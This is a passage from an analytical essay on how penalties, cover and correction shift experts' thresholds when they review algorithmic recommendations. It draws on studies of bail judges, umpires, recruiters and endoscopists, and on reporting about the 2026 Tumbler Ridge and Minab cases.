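The allegations about NaviHealth are more serious. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages care for older Americans who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that, according to internal documents, the company had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. Former employees told the reporters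 that staff could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It described the predictions as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need.

If the former employees' account is right, the target left very little room for judgement, because one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. An employee could meet the target on average by offsetting a longer stay for one patient with a shorter stay for another, but she could not correct an algorithm that set most stays too short without missing the target.

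A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023 alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the 90% isn't a reliable measure of how often the algorithm was wrong. The selective labels problem applies here too, because most denials were never reviewed again.

NaviHealth's alleged target differs from the outcome effect because an employee could miss it by being right that a patient needed extra days. Distance from the prediction would itself count as poor performance, so nobody would have to investigate whether the patient needed them.

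### How flags become liabilities

At a bank with no such target, an analyst's flags could still gradually count against her. Most of them produce no finding, so her supervisor begins to think of her as someone who raises false alarms. He then investigates fewer of her flags, which produces fewer findings and makes her record look worse, and eventually she raises fewer flags.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

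| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Most well-founded flags produce no finding | Follows from arithmetic when problems are rare |
| Supervisors rate an unconfirmed flag below a confirmed one | Repeated experiments with audit seniors |
| Supervisors rate an unconfirmed flag below silence | Marshall and colleagues found no such penalty among auditors |
| Managers penalise disagreement with an AI | One laboratory experiment |
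| Low ratings harden into a bad reputation | No direct test in these studies |
| Supervisors pay less attention to that person's later flags | Indirect evidence, from false alarms raised by software |
| Fewer inquiries make the person's record look worse | Follows from arithmetic if the record counts every flag |
| The person raises fewer flags | An open question in the auditing experiments |

The fifth row may be weaker than it looks. Audit juniors work for several supervisors in a year, and Brazel and colleagues point out that some supervisors are less prone to the outcome effect. A junior whom one senior marks down may be judged fairly by the next. The bank's analyst has one supervisor and a running total on a spreadsheet, so is less likely to be judged anew.

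The evidence for the sixth row is that auditors show less professional scepticism in response to a data tool's red flags when the tool has a high rate of false positives. A supervisor may treat an analyst's flags in the same way, but he can also ask for her reasons, so her reputation need not depend entirely on her record.

The arithmetic in the seventh row can do a lot of damage by itself. The analyst in the worked example raised 212 flags, of which 12 were right. Suppose that she is equally good every year, but her supervisor responds to each disappointing year by investigating half as many flags as before, chosen at random:

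| Year | Flags investigated | Expected findings | Findings as a share of all flags | Findings as a share of investigated flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 12 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 106 | 6 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 53 | 3 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | About 27 | 1.5 | 0.7% | 5.7% |

By the fourth year, her confirmation rate has fallen below 1%, the break-even point for an inquiry. The supervisor's own decisions caused the whole decline, although the spreadsheet now seems to show that he was right to ignore her. If he had divided her confirmed flags by the number he investigated, he would have seen that the rate had not changed. The bank could make this correction without new inquiries if it records which flags somebody investigated.

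A finding can break the cycle. The seniors rated Sam highly for discovering a misstatement, and one finding carries as much weight as about 59 unconfirmed flags in judging an analyst's skill. An analyst who raises 212 flags a year will probably get at least one finding even in the fourth year. But one who raises ten a year, with only one in eight investigated, would wait about 14 years on average for a finding.

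The last step, when an analyst stops raising flags, matters most, because an analyst who keeps raising them despite a poor record still gives the bank a chance to act. Brazel and colleagues do not establish whether audit staff begin to ignore inconsistencies, or stop looking for them, after supervisors have repeatedly penalised them for finding nothing.

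## How does the cost of disagreeing change what experts report and notice?

An analyst who expects her supervisor to hold unconfirmed flags against her has a reason to raise fewer of them, even if her opinion of each account stays the same. A simple model shows how many fewer she would raise. Evidence from courts and sport suggests that experts shift their thresholds when the personal consequences of a mistake change. Penalties for disagreeing may also affect whether experts look for problems at all.

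### The deviation-cost model

McLaughlin and Spiess describe a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one after a machine recommends one of them. At the bank, the risky action is to approve the furniture importer's account and the safe one is to flag it. The analyst and the bank agree that a needless inquiry costs *c*₁ and approving a bad account costs *c*₂. But the analyst also bears the cost of deviation, a personal penalty *D*, if she flags an account the machine recommended approving and it turns out to be sound.

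If she thinks the probability of a problem is *p*, staying silent gives her an expected loss of *p* × *c*₂. Flagging gives her an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(*c*₁ + *D*). She does better by flagging when

$$p > \frac{c_1 + D}{c_1 + c_2 + D}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), or 1% at the costs of 1 and 99 used earlier. With a penalty of 9, it is 10/109, or 9.2%. The accounts she flagged in the earlier example had an average 5.7% chance of a problem. The bank would still want to hear about an account with that chance, but she would keep the doubt to herself. A penalty of about 5 would be enough to stop her from reporting it, while it would take a penalty of about 32 to stop her from reporting her one-in-four doubt about the importer.

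These penalties look large because in the model she weighs the bank's losses as if they were her own, which few employees do. If she gives them only a tenth of that weight, a penalty of 0.9 raises her threshold to the same 9.2%.

A higher threshold also makes her record look better. Take an analyst with the same ability as before (a *d'* of about 2.3) and the same 10,000 cleared accounts, 20 of them bad. If her suspicions follow the normal curves that *d'* assumes, and investigators miss nothing, the two thresholds give these results:

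| | No penalty (threshold 1%) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 9.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad accounts flagged** | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| **Sound accounts flagged** | 318 | 22 |
| **Confirmation rate** | 4% | 21% |
| **Net benefit to the bank** | about 1,020 | about 560 |

With the penalty, her confirmation rate is five times as high, but she catches fewer than half as many launderers and is worth only slightly more than half as much to the bank. A manager who watched only the confirmation rate would wrongly conclude that the penalty was working.

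The penalty affects her most when she is unsure. If she has found a forged invoice and knows the account is bad, she risks nothing by flagging it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty grows without limit, a person goes against the machine only when almost certain to be right. They also prove that a recommendation can make decisions worse, because the penalty can suppress more of the person's private information than the recommendation adds. They therefore consider having the machine withhold its recommendation in uncertain cases.

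### How large is the penalty likely to be?

Part of the penalty may come from the analyst's own psychology. McLaughlin and Spiess draw on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, which holds that people judge results against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the model's approval is the analyst's reference point, a needless inquiry feels like a loss and catching a laundering case feels like a gain.

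This effect is small at the bank's costs. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a needless inquiry feels like a loss of 2 instead of 1, which is the same as adding a penalty of 1. Her threshold rises only from 1% to 2%. A penalty of 9 would have to come mostly from other people, such as the supervisors and managers whose ratings and bonuses the previous section described.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect those people to be lenient about cautious mistakes. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but will rarely face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape criticism because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Flagging is also cautious, so by this argument *D* may be small. Marshall and her colleagues similarly found that supervisors did not penalise auditors who investigated a suspicion and found no misstatement.

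In one respect, however, the analyst's position is the reverse of the judge's. If she flags a sound account, the bank's investigation reveals her mistake, but if she stays silent about a bad one, her mistake may never come to light.

### Cover for people who agree

A recommendation can also discourage dissent by making agreement safer. If the importer is caught laundering money next year, the analyst can point out that the model cleared the account too. This cover reduces the part of *c*₂ that falls on her. Without any penalty for unconfirmed flags, cover would have to remove 90% of the blame she would feel for a missed launderer to raise her threshold from 1% to 9.2%. Cover and penalties also reinforce each other. Halving the blame raises the threshold from 1% to about 2% when there is no penalty, but from 9.2% to about 17% when the penalty is 9.

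Albright's study of bail in Kentucky is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding much information. In early 2011, a court officer described each case to a judge by telephone and could mention whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high. The judge then set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The algorithm stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

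After the law took effect, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to decisions for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Judges already had access to the ratings, so the law should have changed little if recommendations mattered only as information. Albright also looked at defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk, where a single point on the algorithm's scale determined whether the recommendation applied. For them, lenient decisions rose by 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

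Some of that rise may still reflect new information, because judges could ignore the ratings before the law and had to consider them afterwards. To estimate how often judges had already used the ratings, Albright compared cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% puts the recommendation's own effect on marginal cases at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

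Albright also examined people accused of minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges could recognise these defendants as low risk with little help from an algorithm, yet lenient decisions rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say she followed the state's advice. The results fit this explanation, but the court data don't measure what judges feared. Judges may also have taken the law as an instruction, or as a sign of how much risk the state would accept. Before the law, they had released only 32% of defendants without money bail, and the law recommended doing so for 90%. A bank's software lacks the authority of a statute, so the word "cleared" on a screen may have a weaker effect.

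Kentucky's recommendation still resembled an automated approval, because it advised judges to release a defendant unless they had a reason not to. Two analysts who see the same risk score might therefore act differently if only one also sees that the model has cleared the account.

Albright cites other research that suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Hausman found that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied arithmetic errors in sentencing guidelines that made some recommended sentences too high and others too low. They found that the errors affected the sentences judges imposed. If judges didn't notice the errors, they may simply have believed the recommendations.

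### Judges before an election

Judges who face re-election have more to lose from a mistake that voters can see just before the vote. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote.

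Judges probably follow the algorithm more closely near an election because their thresholds change temporarily. Their respect for the algorithm is unlikely to rise and fall within a few weeks, and their skill is unlikely to change that quickly. Angelova and colleagues found little change in defendants' misconduct, which suggests that following the algorithm more closely did not help judges choose whom to detain.

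These judges moved towards the algorithm when it recommended the cautious option. If it had recommended release, they might have moved away from it for fear of a damaging headline. The bank's analyst might likewise fear a lawsuit and flag more of the accounts that the model had cleared.

### Umpires who expect correction

It is often impossible to say whether an individual court decision was a mistake. Tennis calls are easier to check because a ball lands either in or out. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check where the ball landed. The official makes the call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and a stadium screen then shows everyone whether the call was right.

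*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could judge both sets of calls by the same standard. They also reconstructed the officials' original calls, including those that challenges later reversed.

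Officials became more willing to call a close ball in. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. A change of threshold would produce this pattern, whereas if officials had become worse at seeing the ball, both kinds of error should have increased.

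The likely reason is that reversing a wrong "out" call causes more trouble. When Hawk-Eye corrects an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it to a player, and either decision can start another argument. Officials seem to have accepted more wrong "in" calls, which are easy to correct, to avoid wrong "out" calls, which can lead to disputes.

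Their behaviour within matches supports this account. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials shifted their later close calls away from the same mistake, and the shift was generally larger after a wrong "out" call. Officials were 11.5 points more likely to call later close balls in after a reversed "out" call than after a challenge that upheld one. The equivalent shift towards "out" after a reversed "in" call was 6.7 points and less certain.

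The comparison between periods is weaker than it first appears because the earlier sample includes only seven tournaments. When the researchers compared only events they had observed in both periods, the gap between the changes on either side of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. They also can't separate fear of disputes from embarrassment or learning. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls.

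Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care when a machine could catch their errors, a common worry among employers. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the officials' original error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, although the difference could be chance. On the closest balls, wrong "in" calls rose about twice as much as wrong "out" calls fell, so officials may have made slightly more errors there in total.

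Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The home-plate umpire still decides whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at passed through the strike zone, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask an automated system to check the call. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed about 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. For each season they estimated where umpires drew the edge of the zone and how sharply their calls changed from ball to strike at that edge. These correspond roughly to threshold and sensitivity in signal detection theory.

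In 2026 the edge moved further towards the automated zone than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted, while its sharpness stayed close to trend. Among fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches outside the automated zone, down from an average of 41.9%. They called balls on just over 15% of pitches inside the zone, which was almost unchanged. Umpires seem to have adopted a stricter standard for strikes without becoming much better at judging where the ball went.

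However, the league also changed the official strike zone in 2026. Lee and her colleagues measured every season against one fixed zone and adjusted for the official definitions, but the new zone and the challenge system began at the same time for all umpires. Some of the movement may therefore reflect the new zone rather than fear of correction.

Individual corrections had short-lived effects. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, though a small effect may have persisted. After the system changed a strike to a ball, the zone shrank, as expected, but this could have been chance.

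Umpires whose calls move closer to the automated zone become more accurate by definition, because the league has made that zone the standard for challenged calls. The bank's model does not define the correct decision, but if the bank treats each of the model's clearances as correct unless someone proves otherwise, analysts may adapt to the model's mistakes as umpires adapt to the zone.

### Effort and attention

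The experts discussed so far formed an opinion and then decided whether to act on it. But forming an opinion takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when they have a good model. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. He told them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, and he could check their judgements against test scores. Some recruiters worked alone. The rest received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which.

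Recruiters with any AI did better than those working alone, but those whose AI was 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI less automatically. The difference in recruiters' accuracy was clear when the score accounted for their confidence in each decision, but less certain when it counted only whether the decision was right.

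Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking a case has a cost, *C*, and reveals the right answer. Checking is worthwhile only if, after seeing the AI's advice, a person puts the probability that an applicant is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1 and the AI leaves her 95% sure that an applicant is good, she accepts them without checking, although she will be wrong one time in twenty. A more accurate AI leaves fewer applicants in that range, so she checks fewer of them and misses more of the errors she could have caught. As the AI improves, her final accuracy can therefore fall before rising again as the AI approaches perfection.

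The assumption that checking always gives the right answer exaggerates the effect. If people often make mistakes when they check, they lose less by trusting the AI. The recruiters also earned a fixed fee for an hour's work and a bonus of no more than $20, so they had a reason to finish early. The experiment was too short for them to have lost much skill, and the simplest interpretation is that they looked less carefully.

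More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit of the weaker AI. They did worse than less experienced recruiters when the AI was always right, because they overruled it more often. This fits the earlier evidence that independence helps experts only when they have something to add.

A penalty for unconfirmed flags could also discourage experts from looking, although neither this model nor McLaughlin and Spiess's includes that link. In the worked example, reviewing 10,000 accounts without a penalty is worth about 1,020 to the analyst if she shares the bank's costs, or 0.10 per account. With a penalty of 9, each wrong flag costs her 10 instead of 1, and her gain from the same review falls to about 360, or 0.036 per account. If opening an account's list of transfers takes effort worth 0.05, she will open it without the penalty but not with it.

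In the second case, a confidential survey of private doubts would not reveal the penalty's effect, because she would have none to report.

### Lost skill

An expert who stops examining cases may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during the procedure, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

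The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The AI was off during all of these procedures, so the doctors can't have been following its advice. Working with it at other times may have changed how they searched.

The detection rate may have fallen because doctors used to an AI drawing boxes around growths searched less actively when it was off, even if they could still recognise a growth as well as before. This is at least as plausible as a loss of skill, because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. If so, a reminder to search carefully might restore the old rate within days, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Changes in patients or workload could also explain part of the fall, because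 the study compared different patients in different months instead of assigning doctors at random to use the AI.

The umpires showed no comparable decline. Tennis officials were at least as accurate after Hawk-Eye review began, and baseball umpires' sharpness followed its earlier trend in their first season with the automated system. Both groups still had to judge every ball before any machine review, so they kept practising, whereas the endoscopists worked with an AI that highlighted growths while they were still looking. That difference may explain the results, but spotting growths and calling strikes are too dissimilar to support a firm conclusion.

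### When people avoid looking dependent on AI

Some people have the opposite worry, that relying on AI will make them look lazy or incompetent. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people recruited online. They classified 50 blurred images, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answers. One answer, chosen at random, could earn them $5 if it was correct, and they earned nothing extra for using the AI.

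Every participant had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Knowing this reduced their use of the AI by 4.5 percentage points, or about 10%, and their accuracy by 2.7 points. They were also more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call. The researcher was a stranger with no power over their pay, so a little social discomfort was enough to make them give up correct answers.

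The participants were not experts, and classifying blurred images is a weak measure of professional competence. Almog expects stronger effects at work, where people care more about what their colleagues think. But the pressure could be weaker there, because employers often encourage staff to use AI and colleagues may see it as normal.

Whether this pressure leads to more flags depends on what other people can see. In the experiment, changing an answer to match the AI was visible. At the bank, agreeing with the model means doing nothing, and the spreadsheet counts only the analyst's flags, so she is more likely to worry about looking troublesome than dependent. A radiologist who must sign a report saying that she accepted the AI's diagnosis might feel more pressure to show independence.

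An expert who disagrees with a model to look competent is no more likely to be right than one who agrees with it to avoid blame. Both motives make an expert's response a less reliable guide to what she thinks about the case.

### Thresholds, beliefs and skill

These studies differ in how well they can tell a changed threshold from a changed belief, a loss of attention or a loss of skill:

| Study | What changed | Explanation that the design makes unlikely | Explanations that remain |
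|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, Kentucky bail | More lenient decisions | Better information about risk, in most cases | Cover, or respect for the new law |
| Angelova and colleagues, elections | More detentions on the algorithm's advice, then a return to normal | Lost skill or lasting trust in the algorithm | Fear of blame, or a wish to look tough |
| Almog and colleagues, tennis | More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls | A general loss of accuracy | Fear of disputes, embarrassment or learning |
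| Lee and colleagues, baseball | The position of the called strike zone | A change in sharpness | Fear of correction, or the new official zone |
| Dell'Acqua, recruiters | Less time and effort with a better AI | Lost skill | Trust in the AI, or saving effort |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Fewer adenomas found without AI | Following the AI's advice | Lost skill, less attention or different patients |
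| Almog, image classification | Less use of the AI's answers | Money, or differences in the AI's advice | Discomfort at being judged, or a guess that the researcher disapproved of using AI |

The baseball study separates threshold from sensitivity most directly, because it estimates both from the same calls. The tennis study does so less formally, by showing that the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. The Kentucky judges provide the best evidence that a recommendation itself can change professionals' decisions. But nobody recorded what the judges thought about each defendant's risk, so the conclusion that their beliefs stayed the same is an inference from the fact that they already had the ratings.

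None of these studies observed professionals reviewing a fallible model's approvals under a known penalty for unconfirmed flags, so the size of *D* at a real bank or hospital is unknown. The penalty of 9 used here is only an illustration, but the penalty does not have to be large to suppress flags. At the bank's costs, even a penalty equal to the cost of one needless inquiry doubles the threshold and suppresses weak doubts, which make up most of an analyst's flags.

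## What do the Tumbler Ridge and Minab cases show about warnings that were not acted on?

In two cases from 2026, warnings inside an organisation did not prevent an attack. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discussed a user's violent conversations eight months before she killed eight people, most of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the US military, an analyst had reportedly recorded in 2019 that a building in the Iranian city of Minab had become a school. A missile strike destroyed it on the first day of the war with Iran. Neither case is simply one of an expert deferring to a model, because OpenAI's software flagged the conversations rather than approving them, and the people choosing targets in Iran apparently never saw the analyst's note.

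### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her conversations for human review. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the police. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's standard for contacting them, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

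Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

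OpenAI and its critics disagree about who made the decision and why. Seven victims' families sued in April, and thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

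British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. It too alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, and it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said they report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations played any role. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended telling the police or, if they did, who turned them down. Summaries of the *Journal*'s report also differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while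 Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the employees who debated the matter decided against a referral.

The wording of the standard may matter more than who applied it. The standard required a risk to be both credible and imminent, and the conclusion that the lawsuits attribute to the investigators addresses only credibility. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. The investigators could therefore have been right about the danager while the company was right that its standard ruled out a referral.

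Suppose a user has a 5% chance of committing a shooting in the coming year, and it is equally likely to happen in any week. The chance of a shooting in the next week is about 0.1%. A strict imminence test would rule out reporting this user to the police for almost the whole year, although many people would want the police to know about a 5% risk.

One reason for a strict test is that police visits can frighten or endanger people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Another is that users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect that to bring the police. But OpenAI's standard seems to have left few options between banning an account and calling the police. The ban closed one account but didn't keep the user off the service, and it ended any chance of learning more from that account. Banks have an intermediate option, the suspicious activity report, which doesn't call for an immediate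 police visit.

It is unclear how much the standard has changed. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, but its published policy was still to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That wording drops "serious physical" but keeps both main conditions. Staff may now interpret it more broadly, but outsiders can't check. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for reporting users to the police. This would take the decision away from companies, but a threshold that also required imminence would have changed little in June 2025.

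Outsiders also cannot judge the conversations for themselves. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Some employees did speak up, and their managers apparently heard them, so the personal risk of dissenting does not explain this failure well. The employees had a lower threshold for contacting the police than the company did. Protecting them from retaliation would not have changed the result, and even a formal route for dissent might only have led to someone else who applied the company's standard.

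### The note about the school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school took place on 28 February 2026. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, according to an AP reconstruction. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

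An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the military's official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody corrected the database. An anonymous US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know about it.

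It is unclear from these accounts whether the analyst asked anyone to take the building off a target list. If not, the note recorded a fact without requesting action, and no one had a duty to answer it. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. In 2020, the US Congress's audit office had described long-standing deficiencies in the system.

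In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI considered a warning and decided not to act on it. In Minab, the note apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it, so a lower threshold or a fairer supervisor would have made no difference.

A less specific warning did reach people. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

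An alert that data is old doesn't show that a building is a school. The reports don't say how many other targets in Iran had the same alert, but many may have, since some of the military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If so, the alert gave officials a reason to check all of those targets, but not to check Minab first.

The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is not known whether US Central Command, which ran the operation, used it before this strike.

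### Human error or reliance on AI

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the Minab strike to human error. Suspicion had soon fallen on AI because Palantir's Maven software helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the compound had probably been on a target list for years. The military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the compound was stationary. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add this information to the database. Albergotti suggests AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

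In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry saw reliance on AI as one of the causes. Erfan (2026) gives a detailed summary in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, and says that Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The article's headline overstates AI's role, because the officials also blamed outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.

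Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

If staff did expect Maven to catch old data, that expectation is the part of the case that most resembles deference to an automated approval. They would have made an omission error by assuming the intelligence was sound because the software showed no warning. Palantir's account, however, is that nobody had set Maven up to check the intelligence, so the lack of a warning would not have meant that the data had passed a check.

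Both explanations may be partly right. Human failures left the school in the target database for years, and hurried reliance on software may have removed the last chance to notice. How far AI is to blame depends on whether analysts with more time would have found the mistake. They might not have, because earlier reviews of the building had also missed it. Albergotti adds that reviewers who didn't compare current and older images would have had little reason to suspect anything.

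AI could also have contributed even if no one trusted it too much. If Maven made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day, it also left people less time to check each one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes an interview in which Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, makes a similar point.

The Pentagon's findings might settle some of these questions, but it had not released them by 26 November 2026. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted in a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT said the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, however, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published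 a letter dated 13 July demanding the complete, unredacted investigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

The administration had still not formally accepted responsibility for Minab when AP published its reconstruction in July, although officials had told several news organisations that the United States was probably or certainly responsible. President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

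Publication may not solve the whole problem either. A retired service member told Just Security, a law and policy journal, that senior leaders' attitudes shape what a commander considers worth investigating.

### Learning from warnings that came before a disaster

The public knows about these warnings because people died. If Van Rootselaar had never attacked anyone, the discussion at OpenAI would probably have stayed private, and if the police had stopped her in 2025, nobody could have proved that she would otherwise have killed. News reports therefore leave out most false alarms and many successes. The outcome effect also applies here, because knowing the outcome makes a warning look clearer than it did beforehand.

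Let *q* be the share of unheeded warnings that lead to serious harm. Let *r<sub>H</sub>* be the chance that the public hears about an unheeded warning if harm follows, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the chance if none does. Among the unheeded warnings that the public knows about, the share that ended in harm is

$$\frac{q\,r_H}{q\,r_H + (1-q)\,r_0}$$

Suppose the public hears about 90% of the unheeded warnings that are followed by harm, but only one in 100,000 of the rest. If harm follows 10% of all unheeded warnings, it will have followed 99.99% of those the public hears about. If harm follows only 0.1%, the figure is still about 99%. The news would look much the same in both cases, even though an unheeded warning is 100 times as likely to be followed by harm in the first case.

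That difference matters a great deal to a company choosing a threshold. Suppose OpenAI had seen some number of accounts as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, exactly one of those users went on to kill, and telling the police would have had a 50% chance of preventing the attack. The table shows how harmful the attack would have to be, compared with one needless referral, to justify referring them all. The numbers of accounts are invented.

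| Equally alarming accounts | Needless referrals | Harm of the attack at which referring all of them breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 38 needless referrals |
| 1,000 | 999 | About 2,000 |
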